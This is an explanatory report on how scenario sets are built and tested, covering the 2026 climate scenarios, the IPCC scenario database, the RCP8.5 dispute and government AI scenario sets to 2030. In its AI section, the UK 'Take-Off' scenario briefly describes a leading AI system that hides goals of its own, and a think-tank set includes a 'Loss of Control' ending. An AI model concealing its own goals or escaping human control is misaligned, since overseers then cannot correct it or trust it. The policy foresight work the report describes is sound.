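Van Vuuren and colleagues require every scenario to be plausible but assign no probabilities. They call plausibility a subjective judgement and accept that the real future could fall outside the scenarios' range.

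| Scenario | Storyline | Society | Marker model | Warming in 2100, °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy, and emissions are as high as plausible | SSP3 | GCAM | 3.3 (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | High emissions until mid-century, then deep cuts to net-zero CO₂ by 2100 | SSP5 | WITCH | 2.8 (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | SSP2 | IMAGE | 2.9 (2.2–3.9) |
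| Medium-to-Low | Medium emissions until 2040, then a gradual fall to net-zero CO₂ by 2100 | SSP2 | COFFEE | 2.3 (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Cuts that are likely to keep warming below 2°C | SSP2 | MESSAGE | 1.8 (1.3–2.7) |
| Very Low | Fast cuts, with as little overshoot of 1.5°C as plausible | SSP1 | REMIND-MAgPIE | 1.6 (1.1–2.5) |
| Low-to-Negative | Later cuts and a larger overshoot, then large-scale removal of CO₂ | SSP2 | AIM | 1.7 (1.2–2.5) |

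The warming figures are Hausfather's estimates, relative to 1850–1900. He ran the emissions through 841 versions of FaIR, a simple climate model that takes a tiny fraction of the computing time of an Earth system model. The versions differ to reflect uncertainty about the climate, and the table gives the median and the 5th to 95th percentile range of their results. Earth system models may produce somewhat different numbers.

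The set no longer includes a world without climate policy. Researchers used to need such *baselines* to measure what a policy would achieve. But many countries now have climate policies, so a world that never had any is a counterfactual. Most people at the Reading meeting wanted only plausible scenarios, and the policy group there noted that simple models can handle counterfactuals without using scarce time on the large ones. The Medium scenario now serves as the benchmark. It counts only policies that governments are implementing, so it leaves out national pledges and net-zero targets not backed by policies. Van Vuuren and colleagues stress that it is not the most likely future, since policies rarely stay unchanged for 75 years.

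In the High scenario, countries turn inward, public support for the energy transition fades, and material shortages keep renewable energy from getting cheaper, so it isn't a baseline either. SSP5 would have given similar or slightly higher emissions, but the designers preferred SSP3 because its societies would struggle most to adapt, making it more useful for studying severe impacts. They used SSP5 for High-to-Low, where the world needs money, technology and strong institutions to bring emissions down after 2050.

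Van Vuuren and colleagues explain that the modelling teams built on the SSPs instead of writing new storylines largely for pragmatic reasons, because detailed numbers were already available and the teams could implement them in time. Experts updated the population and income tables in 2024. World population in SSP2 now reaches 9.9 billion in 2100, a billion more than before, and income per person is 10–25% lower in most SSPs. The storylines have changed little since the 2010s. Four of the seven scenarios use SSP2 and none uses SSP4, although some participants in Bangkok had suggested that modellers draw on the full set of SSPs or extend it. The new set therefore covers a wide range of climate policies but a fairly narrow range of societies.

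The three lowest scenarios span only 0.2°C in 2100 by Hausfather's estimates, while earlier research suggested that two scenarios must differ by about 0.25–0.3°C for Earth system models to produce clearly different climates. Their paths differ more. Low-to-Negative overshoots further than Very Low and then removes 2,360 billion tonnes of CO₂ from the air by 2150, compared with 655 billion in Very Low. Researchers can compare the two to find out whether the damage from an overshoot is reversible. To separate such small differences from natural variation in the weather, Van Vuuren and colleagues ask groups to run each scenario at least five times if they can, with priority for the low ones.

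### What the scenarios leave out

None of the seven scenarios includes damage from climate change. Even in High, where warming passes 3°C, the heat does not reduce harvests or slow the economy. The ecosystem assessment had a similar gap because its models could not represent the feedback, but the climate designers left the damage out on purpose. Impact researchers will calculate it later, and would count it twice if the scenarios already included it. Integrated assessment models also cover only some kinds of damage, so including only those would give a partial and rather arbitrary result.

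This makes the work easier to divide, but it weakens the claim that High is plausible. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that they judge it plausible only if there are no climate impacts. That assumption matters most in High, where the damage would be greatest.

The scenarios also become less detailed after 2100. The integrated assessment models stop there, so the designers extend each scenario to 2500 with simple rules. In High, for example, emissions stay roughly level until 2180 and then fall to zero over the next century, which leaves the world about 6°C warmer than before industrialisation. The designers check these extensions only against physical limits such as fossil fuel reserves, and High may exceed those limits. They keep it because researchers who study ice sheets and sea level need a very warm case.

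### Choosing seven runs out of ninety

Several models ran each scenario, producing around 90 candidates (Kikstra, Högner and colleagues, 2026, *CMIP7-ScenarioMIP emissions set and probabilistic climate outcomes*). A working group of the modellers' own consortium organised the vetting and the choice of markers. A marker mainly had to represent the scenario's description accurately. The organisers also discussed the selection with representatives of CMIP and potential users.

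Before a marker goes into an Earth system model, its emissions have to match the historical record. Suppose the marker puts 2023 emissions at 38 billion tonnes of CO₂, but the historical estimate is 40 billion (both figures invented). Without a correction, emissions would drop abruptly in the first year of the scenario. The team raises the start of the pathway to 40 billion and lets the correction shrink over time. It then spreads the emissions over a map and runs simple climate models to estimate the warming.

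In earlier rounds, climate modellers took the concentration of CO₂ in the air as given. This time, groups with suitable models will enter CO₂ emissions and let their models calculate how much the oceans and forests absorb. The results will probably vary more between models, but they'll reflect the uncertainty more accurately.

ScenarioMIP (2026) lists seven teams, each of which supplied one marker. This spreads influence evenly, but it also means that no two markers come from the same model. If Low and Very Low differ in how much forest is planted, the reason may be the climate target, the assumed society, or differences between the models used, MESSAGE and REMIND-MAgPIE. The ecosystem assessment had the opposite problem because it used one set of models for all four scenarios.

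A marker can also differ from its description. Medium-to-Low was supposed to reach net-zero CO₂ in 2100, but Hausfather's figures show that in the marker run the world is by then removing 9 billion tonnes a year more than it emits. ScenarioMIP plans to release the other runs of each scenario, which will help researchers separate the effects of the scenario from those of the model.

### The IPCC's database

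Governments ask the IPCC some questions that seven scenarios can't answer, such as how fast coal use would have to fall to limit warming to 1.5°C. To answer them, the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions gathers as many model runs as it can. For its 2022 report, modellers could submit published runs during a 22-month open call. The resulting database, hosted by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, contains 3,131 scenarios, including national and sectoral ones (IIASA, 2022).

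*Influence of individual models and studies on quantitative mitigation findings* (Sognnaes and Peters, 2025) reports 2,304 global runs, of which 1,686 passed vetting and 1,202 also had enough data for the IPCC to estimate their warming. *The IPCC Sixth Assessment Report WGIII climate assessment of mitigation pathways* (Kikstra, 2022) gives a total of 2,266 submissions but the same final figure.

The vetting compared each run with the recent past. Total CO₂ emissions in 2019 had to be within 40% of the real figure, and only 23 runs failed that test. Electricity from solar and wind in 2020 had to be within 50% of 8.51 exajoules, and 377 runs failed. The nuclear power test ruled out 266 runs and the methane test 139, with some runs failing several tests. The IPCC's writers set the limits by expert judgement. All eight tests in Kikstra's list concern the years up to 2020, so a run could pass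 them and still follow an implausible path afterwards.

Four models, REMIND, MESSAGE, IMAGE and WITCH, produced two-thirds of the 1,202 remaining runs, and almost half of the runs came from a single research project, ENGAGE. Submission is voluntary, and some groups publish and submit many more runs than others. The data requirements also narrowed the range of models. Groups submitted runs from more than 50 models, but only 13 of those models had any runs that passed vetting and received a warming estimate.

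This matters more because the IPCC uses the database to report medians as well as to show what is possible. One of the best-known medians is a 43% fall in greenhouse gas emissions between 2019 and 2030 in scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. Governments wrote that figure into the agreement at their 2022 climate summit in Sharm el-Sheikh. REMIND produced 41 of the 97 runs behind the median, and its runs tend to cut emissions slowly at first and faster later. When Sognnaes and Peters removed REMIND, the median rose to 50%. The median fall in coal use by 2050 went from 95% to 83%. The median for scenarios that limit warming to 2°C is also 83%, so the mix of models affected the coal figure about as much as the choice between the two targets.

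Removing 41 of 97 runs is a severe test, and it does not show that REMIND is wrong. Equal weighting is no easy solution either, because the result depends on what is weighted equally. The median year in which greenhouse gas emissions reach net zero is 2098 if every run counts equally, 2085 if every study does, and after 2100 if every model does. Nobody knows what a representative population of scenarios would be, so scenarios can't be reweighted the way pollsters reweight a sample to match a known population. Sognnaes and Peters recommend that the IPCC report the full range of results and explain which assumptions drive them, instead of relying on medians.

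Participants in Bangkok also discussed a "live" database that researchers would update continuously. *Mitigation benchmarks from the 2025 community update of global emissions pathways* presents a curated collection of global runs made since the last assessment. For the next IPCC report, the Scenario Compass Initiative is collecting runs from formal quantitative models that extend to at least 2040. It particularly encourages runs that assume something other than a middle-of-the-road society, and it asked for submissions by 29 September 2026 for the report's first draft. Modelling groups still decide how many runs to send, so the new collection could be as lopsided as the old one.

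## How well have the environmental scenarios held up?

A scenario set can fail even though its writers do not claim that any one scenario will happen. Events may move outside the range between its highest and lowest scenarios, one end of that range may have been implausible on the evidence available at the time, or every scenario may leave out something important.

Checking whether events stayed inside the range is easy, but a scenario set can pass this test just by being very wide. A range from zero emissions to ten times today's level would almost never fail, but would be useless to an engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall.

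Climate scenarios are easier to check than ecosystem scenarios because statisticians publish annual figures for emissions, population, income and energy use. Researchers could also compare the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment's population and income figures with such data, but some of its main results are harder to test. Its estimate of plant species lost, for example, gives no date by which the losses should occur.

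### Thirty years of emissions

Pedersen, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions*, compared four generations of climate scenarios with events since 1990: the IPCC's sets of 1990 and 1992, SRES, and the SSPs without climate policy. Emissions of CO₂ from fossil fuels and industry grew by about 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2018 and stayed within the range of the three later sets. Only the 1990 set failed. It had no high-emissions scenario, and actual emissions rose above all its scenarios after 2000.

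Critics have at different times called the scenarios' emissions too high and too low. Emissions grew quickly from 1999 to 2012, close to the high scenarios, and some researchers argued that the top of the range was too low. Growth then fell below 1% a year between 2013 and 2016, which brought emissions back towards the middle. Any judgement of SRES would therefore have depended heavily on the year it was made. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the scenarios did not systematically overestimate or underestimate global emissions.

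Regional errors partly cancel out in the global total. Most scenarios underestimated emissions growth outside the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, and overestimated it inside. Faster economic growth in countries such as China and India and the movement of factories there from richer countries may explain this, but the comparison could not establish the cause. In the 1992 scenarios, energy from non-fossil sources also grew by 2.8–4.9% a year, while the actual rate was 1.7%. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge that a scenario can match actual emissions even if its assumptions about what drives them are wrong.

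Detlef van Vuuren, who co-wrote the study, also leads the design of the newest climate scenarios. A second study, whose authors include prominent critics of the high scenarios, reached a harsher conclusion.

### Slower growth than expected

In *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth* (2020), Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues looked only at baselines, the scenarios without climate policy. They found that from 2005 to 2017, emissions from energy grew more slowly than in 83% of the baselines collected for the IPCC's fifth report and 73% of the SSP baselines.

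To find out why, they expressed CO₂ emissions as the product of population, income per person, energy per dollar of income and CO₂ per unit of energy. For each factor, they subtracted the observed yearly growth rate from the projected one. The population projections were accurate, and so were the global projections of energy per dollar. Most of the error came from income per person. The recession of 2008–2009 accounts for nearly all the income error in rich countries. In several developing regions, however, the baselines overstated income growth by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points a year, and the timing points to other crises, such as the Arab Spring, the Syrian civil war and Venezuela's inflation.

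A gap like this takes a long time to close. Suppose a baseline has incomes growing by 2.5% a year, but they grow by only 1.5% (both figures are invented). After 15 years, the yearly shortfalls add up to 15 percentage points. To catch up over the next 20 years, incomes would have to grow 0.75 points a year faster than the baseline, or 3.25% a year. Over 80 years, an extra 0.19 points a year would be enough. Burgess and colleagues think incomes are unlikely to catch up with the baselines by 2040, but could do so by 2100.

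The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Emissions can stay inside a range and still be lower than in most of the scenarios, and Pedersen and colleagues also find recent emissions growth near the bottom of the SSP range. The 83% can't be read as the probability that the baselines were wrong, because the number of runs in the IPCC's database depends on how many each modelling group submits. Twelve years that include a global recession are also a short test of scenarios that cover a century. Still, the income error matters because climate policy, which the baselines deliberately left out, cannot easily explain it.

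### The coal in the highest scenarios

The fiercest dispute has been about the scenarios at the top of the range, RCP8.5 (published in 2011) and its successor SSP5-8.5. Both depend on an enormous expansion of coal use. Hadi Dowlatabadi and Justin Ritchie, a co-author of the income study, had questioned this expansion earlier.

*Why do climate change scenarios return to coal?* (Ritchie and Dowlatabadi, 2017) examined 200 baselines from the IPCC's fifth report. Their median for coal in 2100 was 500 exajoules and their maximum was 1,760, compared with about 150 exajoules produced worldwide in 2016. Coal use per person had been roughly level since the 1920s, apart from a recent rise driven by China, but it grew substantially in 98% of the baselines.

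Many models agreed on this because they shared a theory of how much fossil fuel people could extract. Energy companies distinguish *reserves*, the deposits they can profitably extract now, from *resources*, which include deposits that are undiscovered or too expensive to extract. In 1997, the energy researcher Rogner argued that this distinction was too short-term for studies of a whole century, because better technology keeps turning resources into reserves. He assumed that extraction would become 1% more productive each year, so a barrel of oil that costs $40 to extract would cost about $24 after 50 years (40 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 24).

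Rogner then priced the whole stock as if all the future improvements had already happened. Models that used his approach included vast amounts of cheap coal, and many projected a switch to liquid fuel made from coal once oil became scarce. In the model run behind RCP8.5, the cost of investing in coal kept falling, while the cost of investing in solar, wind and nuclear power did not.

Ritchie and Dowlatabadi point out that the research literature had no empirical test of this learning rate for any fuel. When they compared the theory with data, it explained operating costs in oil and gas production well, but it did not explain what had happened to coal. Some models applied the theory less crudely than others. IMAGE, for example, recalculated costs in each period from the amount already extracted.

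Estimates of recoverable coal had also changed. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2016), in *The 1,000 GtC Coal Question*, trace the idea of almost unlimited coal to old estimates that reserves would last 300 years or more at current rates of production. More recent assessments put recoverable coal at 8,000 to 25,500 exajoules. Another research team had estimated a 12% chance of reaching RCP8.5, using an average of 35,000 exajoules and giving old and new estimates equal weight. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi argue that the chance is virtually zero if the outdated figures are excluded.

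A later study, *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*, also puts the chance of emissions above SSP5-8.5 in 2100 well below 1%. It uses probabilistic projections from the research institute Resources for the Future. Such probabilities depend partly on judgement, but a path so near the top of the projected range is hard to defend as a prediction of what will happen without climate policy.

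It is less clear how implausible RCP8.5 looked in 2011. China's coal production was still rising towards a 2013 peak of 2.8 times its 1999 level, and global emissions had been close to the high scenarios for a decade. Somebody extending those trends could reasonably have expected much more coal. But the weakness of the resource theory did not depend on later events, and modellers could have tested the theory before using it.

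### Worst case or business as usual?

A very unlikely worst case can still be useful, for example for testing whether a dam would survive. But many people treated RCP8.5 as the expected future instead of a worst case. The IPCC had dropped the label "business as usual" from its scenarios in the early 1990s, after criticism at its meetings, but researchers kept using it. They often compared RCP8.5 with a low scenario as though the difference between them were the benefit of climate policy. The IPCC's 2019 report on the oceans avoided the phrase but still focused on RCP2.6 and RCP8.5.

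In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, the climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that this was misleading. According to Burgess and colleagues, Hausfather and Peters noted that fossil fuel emissions were already below the RCP8.5 path and that the International Energy Agency (IEA) expected the gap to widen under existing policies. They considered RCP4.5 or RCP6.0, with about 3°C of warming by 2100, more realistic baselines.

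Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 the same year, writing, "If RCP8.5 did not exist, we'd have to create it." According to Woodwell Climate Research Center's *"Worst case" CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*, their own institute's account, they found that total CO₂ emissions since 2005 were within 1% of RCP8.5, and that RCP8.5 was the closest of the four RCPs to the emissions expected by 2050 under current and stated policies. They argued that because many decisions concern the next few decades, a scenario should be judged over that period and not by its coal use in 2100.

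Schwalm's team is right that the time horizon matters. A planner who needs a climate projection for 2040 can use a scenario whose later decades are implausible if its first decades are sound. But the match to 2050 depends on emissions from land use, such as forest clearance, which the IEA does not project. Burgess and colleagues object that Schwalm's team assumed far higher land-use emissions than any of the SSPs did. The match since 2005 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because scenarios that start from the same year take time to diverge, especially when measured by cumulative emissions.

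### The lower top of 2026

In April 2026, Van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the newest climate scenarios, wrote that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", citing cheaper renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions trends. Hausfather ran the highest scenario of each generation through the same simple climate model, so the differences below come from the scenarios, not from advances in climate science.

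| Scenario set | Highest scenario | Warming in 2100, °C (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| SRES | A1FI, a fossil-intensive version of A1 | 4.6 (3.5–6.1) |
| RCPs | RCP8.5 | 4.9 (3.7–6.5) |
| SSPs, previous set | SSP5-8.5 | 4.6 (3.5–6.2) |
| 2026 set | High | 3.3 (2.6–4.4) |

Between 2024 and 2100, the new High scenario emits about 3,820 billion tonnes of CO₂, half as much as SSP5-8.5. It also emits less than SSP3-7.0, the second-highest scenario in the previous set.

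The change became political news in May 2026, when US President Donald Trump announced that the UN's "top climate committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Trump's false claims about the IPCC and 'RCP8.5' climate scenario*, pointed out that the IPCC had made no such admission and that researchers outside it had designed the new scenario set. Eos' *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario* reports that the idea of dropping the highest scenarios was neither new nor controversial among scientists.

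Scientists disagreed about why RCP8.5 was dropped. King (2026) credits climate action in the subtitle of *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario*. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) argue in *On the death of RCP8.5* that the scenario was never likely, even without such action. A more critical post, *How different are RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 climate change impacts?*, accepts that science should update its scenarios but argues that the retreat took too long and that naming climate policy as the main reason is revisionist. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Hausfather as calling it "a reasonable criticism" that people had too often read RCP8.5 as business as usual.

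Projected warming in 2100 is about 1.7°C lower under today's policies than under SSP5-8.5. Hausfather attributes around 0.7°C of this gap to progress in reducing emissions, and the other 1°C to a baseline that was never particularly likely. By his estimate, a realistic path without that progress would have led to about 3.6°C of warming. This split does not apply to the fall from 4.6 to 3.3°C in the table, which compares two high-end scenarios. It also depends on an assumption about what would have happened without the progress, which nobody can observe.

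Extreme warming is still possible even though the highest scenario now has lower emissions, because the climate may respond to emissions more strongly than expected. Hausfather finds a one-in-four chance of passing 4°C by 2150 even in the new Medium scenario, which continues current policies, and about a 60% chance in the High scenario.

### Scenarios that age before anyone uses them

The bottom of the range has moved too, for a different reason. SSP1-1.9, the lowest scenario in the previous set, had emissions falling rapidly from 2020. They did not fall, so the path is now out of reach. SSP1-1.9 allowed about 110 billion tonnes of CO₂ between 2024 and 2100, compared with 310 billion in the new Very Low scenario. Under Very Low, warming has roughly a 90% chance of passing 1.5°C, at least for a time. A scenario of immediate deep cuts becomes more outdated with each year that governments delay,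 even if it was plausible when published.

Slow production makes this worse. Modellers finished the previous set between 2015 and 2017, and it was partly outdated before the climate model runs were complete. Van Vuuren and colleagues note that the IPCC's working group on impacts made only limited use of these runs in its next report, because too few studies based on them had appeared.

Some assumptions were much older than the scenarios that contained them. RCP8.5 reused the storyline of an earlier scenario, A2r, and the model that produced SSP5's marker run still drew on Rogner's approach from 1997. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi criticized that approach in 2017, but the replacement scenario set came out only in 2026.

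Burgess and colleagues recommend updating the scenarios more often and using annual energy outlooks, such as the IEA's, for decisions about the next few decades. Those outlooks have also been wrong, underestimating both the decline of coal and the growth of wind and solar power. Frequent scenario updates would also make it harder to combine studies. Using separate near-term outlooks avoids some of this problem, since the long-term set can stay fixed.

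### What every scenario left out

Pedersen and colleagues, writing during the Covid-19 pandemic, found that none of the four generations of climate scenarios explicitly explored a major crisis or a sudden break in social trends. They also found that financial crises had no lasting effect on global emissions, so this gap may matter little for projecting the climate. It matters more for projecting incomes, and therefore how well people could protect themselves from floods or heat.

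The decision to leave out damage from climate change also means that SSP5-8.5 combines the most warming in the range with great wealth, making today's developing regions far richer in 2100 than developed regions are now. Burgess and colleagues contrast this with research suggesting that the same warming would make many of those regions uninhabitable. Economists disagree about the size of the damage. William Nordhaus, for example, put it at only 8.5% of world output for 6°C of warming, which the growth in SSP5 could easily offset. The contradiction is serious only if the higher damage estimates are closer to the truth.

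AI is another gap. In a 2024 commentary in *One Earth*, Carlsen and colleagues argue that the SSPs hardly consider it. According to a summary by the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), where several of them work, they argue that AI could affect every driver in the SSPs and could quickly make today's scenarios obsolete.

AI could raise or lower emissions. Incomes and energy demand might grow faster than in any of the storylines if AI raised productivity. If it sped up research on batteries or solar cells, each dollar of income might produce less CO₂. Either change could alter the outcome by 2100, and the two might partly cancel out. A modeller could represent some of this by adjusting growth rates and technology costs, but a storyline would also have to cover who controls AI and what happens to people's jobs.

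This omission was easier to excuse when researchers wrote the SSP storylines in the 2010s. The 2026 set still relies on them, so climate researchers are about to spend several more years using storylines in which AI plays almost no part.

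## How have governments and institutes built sets of AI scenarios?

Governments and policy institutes have built their own sets of AI scenarios, which look less than a decade ahead. Three of these organizations, the UK government, a Brussels think tank and the OECD, give fairly detailed accounts of how they built theirs.

The first two teams used *morphological analysis*. An analyst lists the drivers, gives each one two or more possible outcomes, writes out every combination, and strikes out those that contradict themselves or do not matter for the purpose. The method can handle more drivers than a two-axis grid and is easier to check, provided the team publishes its rules for striking out combinations.

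### A vote on thirteen combinations

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) rushed to write its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 so that the results could inform the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted that November. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (GO-Science, 2024) warns that it may have missed some evidence or perspectives because of the rush.

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the report on the updated set, also explains how the team built the original one. With the help of more than 70 experts, the team chose five critical uncertainties: how capable AI would become, who would own it and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how far countries would cooperate. For each, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes in 2030, which gave 32 (2⁵) combinations. It then compared the outcomes in pairs and removed the combinations that seemed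 implausible or incoherent. Thirteen were left, and the experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

The published scenarios differ slightly from the ones that went through this check. The check covered only extremes, but the published scenarios score each uncertainty from 1 to 5, and all five have at least one score in between. "AI 'Wild West'", for example, scores 5 for access, 3 for capability and use, and 2 for safety and cooperation. The writers may have had good reasons for moderating the extremes, but they did so by judgement.

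The 2023 set also had no favourable scenario. Policymakers were supposed to test their ideas against the scenarios, so the writers left out any new action by the UK government. Most of the experts thought AI would need such action to turn out well, so the writers deliberately avoided largely benign futures. International cooperation did not score above 3 in any scenario.

### What the 2026 update changed

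The office published the update in June 2026 with the UK's AI Security Institute and technology ministry. Officials from 13 departments and agencies took part in workshops, and 16 outside experts reviewed drafts or gave advice. The team rewrote its account of the evidence and, after comments from reviewers, made job displacement a sixth uncertainty. Displacement had previously been part of the adoption uncertainty, although firms can use AI widely without dismissing many people.

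| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation | The world in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Progress has slowed, organisations limit what AI may do, and few jobs have gone |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Models that anyone can download nearly match the best, which makes AI cheap and cyberattacks common |
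| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | AI can do most remote work, but people stay involved and the economy booms |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | AI is equally capable, but firms replace their staff and most profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | AI outperforms experts at almost everything, and the leading system hides goals of its own |

The scores are relative to the range the writers considered plausible for 2030, so a 1 for capability still means AI substantially better than in mid-2026, and a 5 for security allows some malicious use.

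The set has three levels of AI capability, and two of them appear in more than one scenario, so readers can see how the same technology could lead to different societies. In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, laws, customs and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, firms automate whole roles from 2029, only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, and unemployment reaches recession levels.

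The update added one new scenario, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities, and revised four earlier ones. Six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5, allow 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations, but the update stayed close to the five that experts had chosen in 2023.

The 2023 set included a useful scenario in which AI was very capable but unpredictable and people used it little (capability 5, use 2). GO-Science later merged it into Take-Off, where adoption scores 4, and every scenario with capability above 1 now has an adoption score of 4 or 5. GO-Science acknowledges that adoption could be low even if capability is high, for example because of laws or organisational habits, but a department that wants to prepare for this has to write its own scenario.

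The update still leaves out action by the UK government, much as the IPCC's scenarios of 2000 left out climate policy. The omission is narrower here because other governments do act. In Take-Off, for example, the leading American companies merge into a partnership with their government, and China nationalises its AI sector. Leaving out UK action makes sense because British officials will use the scenarios to test British policies. But it also means that none of the five scenarios describes what the writers expect to happen, since in 2024 they called it implausible that the UK government would do nothing before 2030.

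### From 512 combinations to ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, published its set in July 2025. Its staff first listed 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI. They then looked for factors that were as independent of each other as possible, and dropped those that mainly acted through others ("upstream") or mainly followed from them ("downstream"). They classed job losses as downstream because these depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. A year later, the British team instead made job displacement a separate uncertainty.

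Nine factors remained, and the staff turned each into a yes-or-no question with a definition:

- *Useful agents*: can AI reliably carry out routine office tasks of more than five steps?
- *Automated research*: can AI make AI research at least three times faster?
- *Guardrails*: do safeguards prevent large-scale misuse?
- *Scalable alignment*: does anyone know how to make AI share its developer's goals even when humans can no longer judge its work?
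- *Narrow US lead*: is the best American developer less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one?
- *Clear front-runner*: is one developer at least a year ahead of all others?
- *Powerful open-weight models*: can anyone download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations?
- *US–China race*: have both governments launched huge projects to beat the other?
- *Safety agreement*: have at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, China and the EU, agreed binding limits?

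Nine such questions give 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The staff looked at pairs and triplets of answers and ruled out those they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. CFG gives four examples, and the table shows how many combinations remain if all four are ruled out.

| Combination struck out | Number removed | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 512 |
| Clear front-runner and narrow US lead, without a safety agreement | 64 | 448 |
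| Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | 112 | 336 |
| Neither automated research nor scalable alignment | 84 | 252 |
| US–China race without automated research | 42 | 210 |

The first rule specifies three of the nine answers and removes every combination that matches, which is one in eight. The second does the same with two other answers and removes a quarter of what is left. The last two rules overlap because both concern worlds without automated research, and together they remove three-eighths.

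Some of the rules are better justified than others. The fourth is a political judgement, since the staff thought that governments would not treat AI as a top security priority unless it was speeding up its own development. The third mostly simplifies the set. If AI never becomes very capable, it matters less whether anyone has solved alignment, so the worlds with and without a solution can be counted as one.

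Taken literally, the first rule removes every future in which China gains a clear lead without a safety agreement, even though such a future contains no contradiction. The rule is logical if the leading company is American, since that company can't be both a year ahead of everyone and less than a year ahead of China. But a Chinese company could be a year ahead of everyone, and the best American developer would then be behind, which also counts as "less than a year ahead".

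The second rule excludes futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. CFG says such futures are possible, but it left them out because misuse matters more to policymakers and the set had to stay small. Without the rule, 280 combinations would remain instead of 210. (The code CFG prints for this rule has "no" for guardrails where the description calls for "yes", but either version removes the same number.) The choice is defensible in a set meant to warn, but it makes the set a poor guide to whether governments should restrict open-weight models, because it includes no future in which such models turn out well.

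The staff may have removed more combinations than these examples. Of the 210 combinations, 84 have AI that can triple the speed of AI research but cannot reliably do routine office work. Removing those as well would leave 126, which the staff would still have had to reduce to about ten.

The Brussels staff grouped similar combinations and asked which groups a policymaker could not do without. They expected to end up with about ten because more would overwhelm readers. The four rules remove 59% of the original list, the same share that the UK analysis happened to remove when it cut 32 combinations to 13. The British experts then had to choose about two in five of the remaining combinations, while the Brussels staff, who had started with a list 16 times as long, had to reduce theirs by a factor of 21. The Brussels staff therefore did most of their selecting by judgement.

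Some of the final content came from outside the analysis. The staff sent drafts to 20 experts from research, civil society and government. To avoid commercial influence, they included no one working in the AI industry. The staff first assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but some experts thought a long, tense rivalry was just as conceivable, so the staff wrote both endings. The staff had also set aside a Chinese move against Taiwan because they considered it an upstream factor, but one of the endings includes it.

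The published set has five scenarios with two endings each:

- *Plateau* ends in "A Bright Winter", after an expensive training run in 2027 brings little improvement, or in "Decentralised Mayhem", with waves of cyberattacks.
- *Big AI* ends in "The Agent Economy" or in "Silicon Blackmail", where a few companies dominate and concentrate on selling products.
- *Diplomacy* turns on a major AI accident, which leads either to "Licensed Utopia", with slow and controlled progress, or to "Unstable Pause", in which competition starts again.
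- *Arms Race* ends in "Hot War", with an invasion of Taiwan, or in "Multipolar World".
- *Take-off* ends in "The Cognitive Revolution" or "Loss of Control".

Scenarios with similar early years share the same opening text until an event separates them. This helps readers find the turning points and see when a decision would matter.

### Four speeds of progress

The OECD's set is simpler because its scenarios differ only in how capable AI becomes. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They reviewed research on what drives AI progress, interviewed nine computer scientists and other specialists, and revised the scenarios after comments from the OECD's expert group on AI futures, but did not use morphological analysis.

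They describe each scenario with the OECD's nine capability indicators: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking about one's own reasoning, learning and memory, vision, physical manipulation, and robotic intelligence. Each indicator runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. They also estimated the longest tasks AI could complete at least half the time in mid-2030, measuring length by the time a human expert would take.

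| Scenario | Historical parallel | Gain on the indicators since 2025 | Software tasks | Mathematics problems | Using a computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 | About 0 | 4 hours | 3 hours | 3 minutes |
| Progress Slows | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s | Up to 1 level | 2 days | 17 days | 3 hours |
| Progress Continues | Steady doubling of computer chips' power | 1–2 levels | 24 days | Over a month | Over a month |
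| Progress Accelerates | Falling cost of DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 | 2–3 levels | Over a month | Over a month | Over a month |

The task lengths come from a short calculation. For software, the length had been doubling about every seven months. In Progress Stalls, it doubles once more and then stops, so a final value of four hours implies a starting point of about two hours. In Progress Continues, it keeps doubling at the same pace. That allows eight doublings between October 2025, when the team stopped collecting evidence, and mid-2030, which turn 2 hours into 512, or about 21 days, close to the published 24. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, so fewer than five fit into the same period and the length reaches about two days.

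A modest change in one assumption shortens the tasks by a factor of twelve. The calculation gives readers something definite to check but does not help them decide which pace is more likely. The interviewed experts mostly expected something like Progress Slows or Progress Continues, but had little confidence in their predictions.

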